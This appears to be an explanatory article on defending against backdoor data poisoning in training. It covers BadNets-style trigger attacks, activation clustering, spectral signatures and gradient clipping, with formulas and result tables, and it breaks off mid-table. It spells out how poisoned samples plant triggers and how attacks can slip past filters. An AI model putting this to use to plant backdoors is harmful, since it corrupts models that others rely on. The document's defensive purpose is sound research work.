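# Training-Time Defences Against Backdoor Poisoning

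## What a poisoning backdoor is and what the defender can do

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden rule inside a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples the model learns from. Whoever trains the model can respond by finding and removing the altered examples, or by training in a way that gives them little effect.

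Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. An image's representation at an inner layer is the vector of activations that the layer produces for it. The last layer gives one probability per class, and the classifier's answer is the most probable class.

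Training sets the weights. The trainer starts with a collection of images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$, and picks a loss function $L$, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. An algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$, a little at a time, to make the total loss small:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} L(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Finally, the trainer measures accuracy on labelled images held back from training. No step in this procedure checks whether a label is correct, or whether a useful visual clue belongs to the object or someone added it.

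### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, poisoned a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, which were classed as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied selected images of stop signs, added a picture about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They built three models this way, one with a yellow square as the trigger, one with a bomb and one with a flower.

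The three backdoored models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained on untouched data. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored model classified the photographed sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

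The training objective explains why this works. With poisoned samples $\tilde{x}$ in the data, all carrying the attacker's label $t$, the total loss has two parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \left( \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, t) \right)$$

The second sum is small only if the model labels stop signs as "speed limit" when they have the sticker, and the first is small only if it still recognises ordinary stop signs. The sticker is the easiest way to tell the two groups apart, so the model learns to respond to it. In a variant of the attack that gave triggered signs random wrong labels, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

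This is dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned samples have the wrong labels. A person who looked at one would see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In clean-label poisoning the labels look right, because the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, the label that triggered inputs are meant to receive. In the road-sign example, the stickers would go on speed-limit signs. The model can already classify those images from their normal features, which makes it harder for the attacker to get it to rely on the sticker. Attackers usually address this by first distorting the images so that their normal features are less useful (Li, Jiang and colleagues, *Backdoor Learning*, 2020). Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), but they are more realistic. For instance, people who submit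 files to a malware database choose the files but not the labels, which come from antivirus tools.

### What each side controls

Gu and colleagues were worried about a dishonest contractor who trains the model on the customer's behalf. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, recast the stop-sign attack as an attack on the training data alone, and most training-time defences assume their version. The attacker can alter some fraction of the training samples, including the labels, but cannot touch the training process or the finished model. This attacker could be a malicious data curator or crowdworker, or anyone who has compromised a source from which the trainer collects data.

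Papers differ on how much this attacker knows. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) assumes an attacker with no knowledge of the model and no access to the rest of the training data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume the attacker knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) also assumes the attacker knows the possible defences, but limits the attacker to half of the training set. Some such limit is hard to avoid because many defences look for a suspicious minority.

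The defender holds all the data, including the poisoned samples, and has full control of training. They can train a model, study how it responds to each sample, then discard it and start again. They don't know the trigger, the target class, or whether an attack has taken place. Some defences also require a clean reference set, a small collection of samples that the defender trusts. Trusted data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that a defender who had plenty of it could train on that alone.

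The defender can do much less when the attacker supplies the model itself. In Li and colleagues' comparison of scenarios, a user who adopts a third-party model controls neither the training set nor the training schedule. With such a supply-chain Trojan, the user's data may contain no poisoned samples.

Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. NIST lists attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Gmail's spam filter, and the malware service VirusTotal. In each case, attackers fed bad samples to a system that kept learning after its release. NIST describes no hidden trigger in any of these attacks, so they are evidence that outsiders can tamper with training data, but not that anyone has done so to plant a backdoor.

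### Measuring an attack and a filter

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes test images that already belong to the target class, since the model should give those the target label anyway. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants both to be high. A defence should bring the attack success rate close to zero without changing clean accuracy.

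The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and it comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues define one for the whole training set and another for a single class. The difference can be large. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to one class, they make up 4.8% of that class but only 0.5% of the whole set. (Tran and colleagues call this a 5% attack, because they divide by the original 5,000.)

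A defence that removes suspicious samples needs two more measures. Precision is the share of removed samples that really were poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the filter removed. If TP is the number of poisoned samples removed, FP the number of clean samples removed and FN the number of poisoned samples missed, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

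Tran and colleagues ran this CIFAR-10 attack many times against their own filter, which scores images by their representations. The filter needs an estimate of the number of poisoned samples, and it removes 1.5 times that number from each class as a safety margin. With an estimate of 250, it removes 375 images per class. The table shows the effect of these removals in two of their experiments.

| | Target class: horse | Target class: bird |
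|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images removed (of 250) | 250 | 193 |
| Clean images removed from the class | 125 | 182 |
| Precision within the class | 67% | 51% |
| Recall | 100% | 77% |
| Attack success rate, before and after | 99.8%, 1.0% | 74.2%, 2.0% |
| Clean accuracy, before and after | 92.60%, 92.57% | 92.27%, 92.64% |

The filter removes more clean images than the table shows. Because the defender does not know which class is the target, the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of these 3,750 images are clean, so precision over the whole set is below 7%. Losing 7% of the clean images did little harm on CIFAR-10, but it might do more in a data set with rare classes or one where unusual examples matter.

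Missed poison is the more serious error, though how serious depends on the attack. In the bird experiment, 57 poisoned images survived, about 0.12% of the remaining training set, but they had little effect on the retrained model. Its attack success rate was 2.0%, close to the 1.2% that Tran and colleagues measured on a model trained without poison. That baseline is rarely zero, because any classifier sometimes mistakes one class for another. But Guo and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 0.01% of the whole training set poisoned. Against a trigger that strong, a recall of 77% could leave a working backdoor.

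### Where a defence can act

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) sort defences in *FLARE* by when they intervene. Sample screening, which they call dataset purification, identifies poisoned samples and removes them from the training set. Poison suppression changes the training procedure so that poisoned samples have little effect, whether or not anyone identifies them. A third group inspects a finished model for a backdoor and may try to remove it. A fourth checks inputs for a trigger once the model is in use.

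Only screening and suppression need control over the data or the training, and most research has gone into other defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it, while hybrids and defences that act only before training are rare. Abad and colleagues regard the focus on post-training defences as a mistake, because the attack has already succeeded by the time such a defence is applied. Their categories do not correspond exactly to screening and suppression. For example, Tran and colleagues' filter cleans the data, but it requires first training a full model on the poisoned set.

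### What defenders had in 2017

Most work on poisoning before *BadNets* dealt with attackers who wanted to reduce a model's overall performance. An early defence described by NIST, Region of Non-Interest, tested how each training sample affected accuracy and rejected samples that lowered it. Another approach removed outliers, on the theory that a sample with a large influence on the model would also look unusual.

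In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied two filters that remove outliers in two-class problems. Let $\mu_y$ be the average of the samples in class $y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ the average of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a sample $x$ only if it lies within a fixed distance of its class average, $\|x-\mu_y\| \le r_y$. The slab filter uses only the sample's position along the line between the two averages and keeps $x$ if $|\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y$. For a defender who uses both filters, Steinhardt and colleagues computed an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attacker could do.

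When the task was telling handwritten 1s from 7s, none of the attacks tested pushed the test error above 4%, even with added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. Film reviews were much easier to attack, with 3% poison raising the error from 12% to 23%. The low error on the digits also depended on the defender knowing the true class averages. When the defender had to estimate them from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift the averages towards the poison and so move the filter. Error on the digits then reached 40% with the same 30% of poison. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes later attacks that beat other outlier detectors by placing poisoned points close to one another.

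A more basic problem with backdoors is that Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee limits a model's average loss on clean data, where a backdoored model does well. Such a model could meet the guarantee in full and still read every stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Rejecting training samples that lower accuracy fails for the same reason. Chen and colleagues note that the defender has no triggered inputs on which to measure the harm.

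The same goes for checking the finished model's test accuracy. Gu and colleagues planted 90 backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits, one for every pair of source and target digit. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest model, and in some cases it was lower. Among their traffic-sign models, the one with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the honest model, and a defender who could compare the two might have become suspicious. But a defender whose only data is poisoned has no honest model for comparison, and the model with the flower trigger would have passed even that test, since its average accuracy was slightly higher than the honest model's.

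Applying the better statistical tools of the time directly to the images was not enough either. Tran and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and found that the pixels of ordinary photographs vary so much from one image to the next that a small trigger does not stand out.

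## Finding poisoned samples in a network's internal representations, 2018

A trigger that is hard to detect in the pixels can still stand out inside a trained network, because training pushes the network to respond to it. Two methods from 2018 rely on this. Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, splits the samples of each class into two groups by their representations, then tests whether either group is poisoned. Spectral signatures, from Tran and colleagues, scores each sample by how far its representation lies from the class average along one direction, then removes the highest-scoring samples.

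### Train, filter, train again

Later papers, such as the attack paper *BppAttack* (2022), often describe spectral signatures and activation clustering as screening the data before training. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) lists spectral signatures among defences that remove poison before training and do not require the defender to train anything, but puts activation clustering among methods for inspecting a trained model. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) still uses the phrase "prior to training" for defences that filter out poisoned samples.

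The description is misleading because both algorithms begin by training a network on the untrusted data, poison included. The defender then runs every training sample through it, records the representations and uses them to find the poison. The defender produces a model for use only after this, either by training again on the filtered data or by repairing the backdoored network. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that most defences said to work before or during training start in the same way. Abad and colleagues class spectral signatures as an in-training defence, which is more accurate.

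The defender has to complete a full training run before filtering anything, and usually another one afterwards. A first network with a working backdoor is useful only for identifying poisoned samples. If the network has not learned to respond to the trigger, its representations may contain nothing that distinguishes those samples.

### Activation clustering

A backdoored network may label both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit". It responds to the features of speed-limit signs in the first image, and to the features of stop signs together with the sticker in the second. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should be visible in the activations even though the label is the same.

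Their algorithm takes each training sample's activations in the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. Earlier layers respond to simple features such as edges, and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, detection was better without them. The algorithm then groups the samples by class. (The text says by label, while the pseudocode uses the class that the network predicts. For a network that has learned its training set, poison included, the two are nearly the same.)

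The activations of one sample can form a very long vector, and distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues therefore compress each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent signals in data. Using six or 14 components worked about as well. The more common principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, worked less well.

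Finally, the algorithm divides each class into two clusters with 2-means. This method looks for two centres, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that make the total squared distance from each compressed vector $z_i$ to its nearest centre as small as possible:

$$\min_{c_1,\,c_2} \sum_i \min\left(\|z_i-c_1\|^2,\ \|z_i-c_2\|^2\right)$$

The k-means algorithm starts here with two provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues tried several other clustering methods and found none that matched k-means for both speed and accuracy.

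In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 2-means put more than 99% of the poisoned samples in a different cluster from the clean ones. But it always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether a cluster is poisoned, and they proposed three tests for this.

**Exclusionary reclassification** trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the samples left out. Let $l$ be the number of samples that receive their original label, and $p$ the number that receive the most common other label. If $l/p$ is below a threshold (1 by default), the defender treats the cluster as poisoned. This should work because a network that never trained on the stickers will classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign. The test also reveals the class that the poisoned images came from, but it requires another training run.

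Comparing the clusters' **relative size** takes much less computation. Clean classes tend to split into two clusters of similar size, while a class with 10% poison splits roughly 90 to 10. A defender who believes that at most a certain percentage of any class is poisoned can flag every cluster that makes up a smaller share of its class.

**The silhouette score** measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the other samples in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the other cluster. The sample's score is

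$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,\,b)}$$

and the score for the class is the average over its samples. A high value means that the clusters are compact and far apart, in which case the defender treats the smaller one as poisoned.

Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to ten classes, with and without poison. The table shows six of these classes. The poisoned samples made up 15% of the class for the digits and speed-limit signs, 30% for the warning signs and 10% for the film reviews.

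| Class | Reclassification score $l/p$, poisoned / clean | Share in smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Silhouette score, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
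| Negative film reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

Exclusionary reclassification was the only test that separated every poisoned class from every clean one by a wide margin. Relative size is unreliable when a class contains a lot of poison. The poisoned cluster made up 29% of the warning-sign class, almost the same share as the smaller cluster in the clean class of 4s. Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but that would miss the poisoned warning signs, because the class had the same silhouette score with and without poison.

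A defender can also look at the clusters directly. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest making a mosaic of each cluster's images or averaging them. The mosaic for the poisoned speed-limit cluster is full of stop signs with sticky notes on them. For text, they list each cluster's most typical words.

### Detection and repair

For the MNIST experiments, Chen and colleagues used a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. They poisoned all ten classes at once, relabelling triggered 0s as 1s, triggered 1s as 2s, and so on. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are high:

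$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering scored 99.96%, while the same procedure applied to the raw pixels scored 15.8%. With 33% poisoned, the raw-pixel score rose to 86.4%, so using the network's representations matters most when little of the data is poisoned.

On the traffic signs that Gu and colleagues had attacked, activation clustering found every poisoned image without a false alarm, both when 15% of a class was poisoned and when 33% was. Chen and colleagues did not test lower rates because, as they mention in a footnote, they could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned.

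They also tested the method on one text classifier, which sorted Rotten Tomatoes film reviews into positive and negative. They added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews and labelled these as negative. When poisoned reviews made up 10% of the negative class, the method again made no mistakes. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and its typical words included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews.

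Real classes are often more varied than the digit 4, and a varied class might split into its natural subgroups instead of into clean and poisoned samples. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into a single class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The F1 score was still 99.68%. They also added poisoned stop signs and speed-limit signs to the warning-sign class, which ranges from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes, and found all of the poison.

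The paper's explanation is that the network has to distinguish 4s from 7s, but not 7s from 8s once they share a label. The poisoned 4s therefore stay close to the ordinary 4s and away from the merged class. A plot of the activations supports this. However, the merged class is an easy case in one respect, because each digit makes up about a third of it. A small, unusual group of clean samples would be harder to distinguish from poison, particularly by size.

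Once the defender has found the poisoned samples, the simplest remedy is to delete them and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster method, in which the defender corrects the samples' labels and continues training the backdoored network on them. The network then learns to classify a 4 with the trigger as a 4. On an MNIST network trained with 33% poison, this reduced the error on a mixture of clean and triggered test images from between 31% and 35% for every class to at most 1.6%. The repair took 14 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. The difference in computation is even larger, because each of the 14 passes covered only the relabelled samples. But the defender needs to know the correct labels, and an error in the clustering would train the network on wrong ones.

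IBM released activation clustering in its open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and spectral signatures is now available there as well.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also look for two groups inside a class, but they look for the one direction along which the poisoned samples separate from the clean ones, rather than trying to draw a boundary around each group.

1. Train a network on the whole training set.
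2. For each class, take the representation $R(x_i)$ of every sample and subtract the class average $\bar{R}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these centred representations vary most.
4. Give each sample the outlier score $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\right)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the $1.5k$ samples with the highest scores from each class, where $k$ is an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples.
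6. Train a new network on the remaining data, starting from random weights.

The direction $v$ is the top singular vector of $M$, the matrix whose rows are the centred representations. It is the unit vector that maximises $\|Mv\|^2$, the sum of the outlier scores.

A small example shows why the poison tends to determine $v$. Suppose a class has 90 clean samples and 10 poisoned ones, each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the groups' averages are 10 units apart. In most directions the variance of the whole class is 1, but along the line between the two groups it is $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 10^2 = 10$, so $v$ points along that line. The class average is 1 unit from the clean group's average and 9 units from the poisoned group's. A typical clean sample therefore scores about 1, and a typical poisoned sample about 81.

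Tran and colleagues found that simpler statistics did not work as well. When they ranked samples by the length of their representations or by their position along a random direction, the clean and poisoned samples overlapped heavily.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma that gives a sufficient distance between the groups. Let $D$ be the distribution of clean representations in a class and $W$ that of the poisoned ones, with averages $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of that class, which must be below one half, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The two groups are separable if

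$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The clean and poisoned samples are called "separable" if there is some distance $t$ from the overall average, measured along $v$, such that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples lie farther out than $t$ and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples lie closer in. This definition allows some samples to fall on the wrong side of $t$. With 10% poison, the clean samples beyond $t$ could be about as numerous as the poisoned ones, so a filter that removed only $k$ samples might leave some poison behind.

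The proof has two parts. The first shows that $v$ points roughly from one group towards the other. Writing $\Delta = \mu_D-\mu_W$, the covariance matrix of the whole class, which gives its variance in every direction, is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The first two terms contribute a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The last term, which comes from the gap between the groups, contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the line between them. Under the lemma's condition this is more than $3\sigma^2$, so the direction of greatest variance cannot be far from that line. It follows algebraically that the two averages are at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$.

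The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a share $\sigma^2/s^2$ of a group's samples can lie more than a distance $s$ from the group's average in any given direction. Setting $s = \sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ makes that share equal to $\varepsilon$, so nearly all the clean samples lie within $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the clean average, and nearly all the poisoned samples lie within the same distance of the poisoned average. The two averages are at least twice that distance apart, so the two ranges do not overlap.

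This sketch leaves out the poison's effect on the average of the whole class, from which the filter measures distances. The poison pulls that average slightly towards itself, which narrows the gap. With 10% poison, the constant in the argument must be about 7.4 instead of 6. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary, and the relationship between distance and poisoning rate stays the same.

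Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the squared distance between the averages must be at least $6/0.1 = 60$, a distance of about 7.7. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, it must be at least $6/0.01 = 600$, a distance of about 24.5. Rarer poison has to lie further away because each poisoned sample adds only a little to the variance of the class. If 1% poison lay at a squared distance of only 60, it would add about 0.6 to the variance along the line between the groups. That is less than the ordinary variance of 1, so $v$ might follow natural variation among the clean images instead.

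The lemma assumes, without proving, that a network will produce this gap. Tran and colleagues expect one because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training should amplify the trigger's signal. Their measurements support this. Adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, from 1,017 to 1,884.

Their figures also suggest that the filter can work when the lemma does not apply. In an experiment with planes labelled as birds, the poison moved the class average by 6.19. Since 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, the averages of the poisoned and clean images were about 68 apart, a squared distance of roughly 4,600. The clean bird images had a variance of about 285 in their most variable direction, so the lemma requires a squared distance of nearly 19,000. Yet the filter missed at most seven poisoned images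 in each of their runs with the same type of network and 500 poisoned images in the bird class.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested 18 attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used a single coloured pixel, an X shape or an L shape as its trigger, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. They took the representations from one of the last layers of a ResNet, a widely used design for image classifiers.

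After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained without poison. This baseline was sometimes quite high. In one attack, the retrained network still classified 8.3% of triggered images as cats, but a network trained without poison did so for 8.0%.

The filter missed the most poisoned images where the backdoor was weakest. In the run described earlier, where it missed 57 of 250 poisoned bird images, the first network's attack success rate was only 74.2%. In a different attack with a success rate of 83.3%, it missed 24 images, and in most runs above 95% it missed none. When Tran and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images in the bird attack, the success rate rose to 89.8% and the number missed fell from 57 to 7. This makes sense if the filter can only find what the network has learned. The weakness of the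 original bird backdoor also helps explain why the 57 remaining images did so little harm after retraining. They were too few to teach the network a backdoor, since even the full 250 had taught it only an unreliable one.

The filter's main drawback is that it discards clean data, at least 3,500 images with the estimate of 250 described earlier. With an estimate of 500, it removes 750 images from each class, or 7,500 in total, of which at least 7,000 are clean (14% of the original training set). Clean accuracy after retraining still stayed between 92.2% and 93.1%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on all of the clean data. The filter removes just as many images when there has been no attack, whereas activation clustering can leave a class untouched if the test does not flag it.

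A conference reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper was concerned about classes that contain several natural groups, such as a class of mammals with bears, dogs and cats. The published paper tests such a class, "pets", which combines cats and dogs. The filter removed every poisoned car image from that class in all eight runs. When poisoned images of cats and dogs were labelled as cars instead, it missed at most six. However, the natural groups here are large, as they were with the merged digits. The experiment also does not test harmless outliers, which the reviewer had asked about.

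A second type of network, VGG, gave similar results, but 250 poisoned images were often too few to plant a backdoor in it. A defender who screens the data with one type of network and then trains another could therefore miss poison that leaves no trace in the first but plants a backdoor in the second.

### What the defender has to know

Neither method needs a clean reference set, which was an advance on the defences of 2017, but both rely on some knowledge of the attack.

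The most important setting is a limit on the poisoning rate within a class. Spectral signatures uses this limit to decide how many samples to remove. If it is too low, poisoned samples remain, and if it is too high, the filter discards clean data. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module defaults to an expected poisoning rate of 33% and a multiplier of 1.5. Under the procedure Tran and colleagues prescribe, these defaults would remove almost half of every class. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that for models that process computer code, the usual settings were not the best in more than two thirds of attack scenarios. Activation clustering also needs a limit for its size test, and its silhouette test assumes that poisoned samples are a minority of their class.

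In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) reran both methods, including with poison making up half of a class. Tamang poisoned images from the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 and gave them the target label. The experiments used a small network, with five training runs for each setting. The clustering method flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. For spectral signatures, Tamang measured the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

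| Poisoned share of the whole set | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success rate | Recall of clustering | Ranking by spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

At 50%, clustering flagged nothing in any run. Tamang thinks the 35% limit probably caused this, since two clusters of equal size would both exceed it. Raising the limit to 50% would not help much, because clean classes also tend to split nearly in half. Even with the limit at 35%, two of the five runs on clean data flagged at least 1,499 images each.

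Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures fail, but the geometry suggests a reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. Both groups are then equally far from it, so the squared score does not separate them. This is also why the lemma requires $\varepsilon$ to be below one half. With ten equal classes and a single target, poisoning 10% of the whole set is enough to make half of the target class poisoned.

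Both methods also need usable labels because they compare samples within a class. Both papers report tests on dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples share most of their features with the clean samples of the target class. Exclusionary reclassification should fail outright in that case, because a network trained without the poisoned images would give them their original label, which is correct. The training text of a language model often has no class labels, so either method would need another way to group the samples.

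### The authors' views on evasion

Chen and colleagues thought their defence would be hard to evade. An attacker would have to make the poisoned samples produce activations similar to those of the target class, without controlling the network's design or training settings. The attacker might achieve this with carefully calculated distortions of each image, but would probably have to distort the test images too, and could no longer rely on a simple sticker. They concluded that "at a first glance, there is no obvious way to circumvent the defense", and called for further work.

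Tran and colleagues were more guarded, describing spectral signatures as "a certain barrier in the design of backdoor attacks". They thought an attacker could get past it only by ruling out such signatures altogether or by showing that ordinary training never produces them. That standard is rather high, since a practical attack only has to keep the signature too weak for the filter to detect on one data set.

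IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, which announced the software release that included activation clustering, said of defences in general: "Adversaries can efficiently bypass deployed defences if they are aware of them." Two of the four reviewers of the spectral signatures paper had raised the same concern. Neither founding paper tested its defence against an attacker who knew about it, and from 2019 other researchers began to build attacks whose poisoned samples do not separate from the clean ones.

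## Limiting each sample's influence on training, from 2019

The first form of poison suppression, which researchers began testing against backdoors in 2019, keeps every sample in the training set but limits how far any one of them can move the model's weights. Poison suppression does not require identifying which samples are poisoned.

### Clipping and noise

At each training step, ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a random batch of samples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in weight space that would increase that sample's loss fastest. It then averages these gradients and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The greater the length of a sample's gradient, called its norm, the more the sample influences the model, and ordinary SGD doesn't limit this influence.

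Martin Abadi and six colleagues introduced differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD, in 2016 to protect the privacy of people whose records are in the training data. It adds two operations to each step. First it clips every gradient $g_i$, shortening it to a maximum norm $C$ if it is longer:

$$\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

Then it adds random Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before updating the weights:

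$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of samples in the batch, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\sigma$, the noise multiplier, sets the amount of noise.

Suppose a batch of 100 contains one poisoned sample with a gradient of norm 20 and 99 clean samples with gradients of norm 1. Clipping with $C=1$ reduces the poisoned gradient's norm to 1 and leaves the clean gradients unchanged. How much this matters depends on the directions of the clean gradients. If they all point the same way, their sum has norm 99. If they point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their sum has a norm of about $\sqrt{99}$, or roughly 10.

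| Contribution to the batch average | Clean gradients agree | Clean gradients unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 99 clean samples together | 0.99 | about 0.10 |
| Poisoned sample before clipping | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Poisoned sample after clipping | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the clean gradients are unrelated, clipping reduces the poisoned sample's influence from twice the combined influence of all the other samples to a tenth of it.

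With $\sigma=1$, the noise along the direction of the poisoned gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the average, as large as the clipped gradient's contribution, so it is hard to tell from one step whether the poisoned sample was in the batch. But the noise is also added in every other direction. In a network with a million weights, its total norm is about 10, ten times that of the clean signal even when the clean gradients all point the same way. Much of this noise averages out over thousands of steps, but it still makes the model harder to train.

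Clipping limits each sample's influence but not the combined influence of a group. Ten poisoned samples whose gradients point in the same direction still contribute 0.10 after clipping, as much as 90 clean samples whose gradients point in unrelated directions. A backdoor attack usually supplies many samples with the same trigger and label, so their gradients may well point in similar directions.

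### High loss as a sign of poison

In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) used DP-SGD both to limit the effect of poisoned samples and to detect them. A network with millions of weights can memorise rare samples, such as poisoned ones, and so have a low loss on them. DP-SGD clips each sample's gradient and adds noise, which makes rare samples harder to memorise but still lets the network learn patterns shared by thousands of samples. The rare samples then have a high loss, which can be used to identify them as outliers.

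Du and colleagues first tested this without any attack. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, mixed some letters into the training set, and ranked the images by their loss to find the letters. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. When letters made up 10% of the data, ordinary training scored 72.2 and DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 10 scored 97.1. When letters made up only 0.1%, the same noise lowered the score from 99.9 to 90.2. The best amount of noise therefore depends on the number of outliers, which a defender doesn't know. They recommend a small amount as generally safe.

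The backdoor test used some MNIST digits with four pixels in the corner inverted and the label raised by one. These poisoned images made up 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the 60,000 training images. The table compares an ordinary convolutional network with networks trained with clipping at $C=1$. The last column gives the same ranking score, this time for finding poisoned images by their loss.

| Poisoned share of the whole set | Training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Detection score |
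|---|---|---|---|---|
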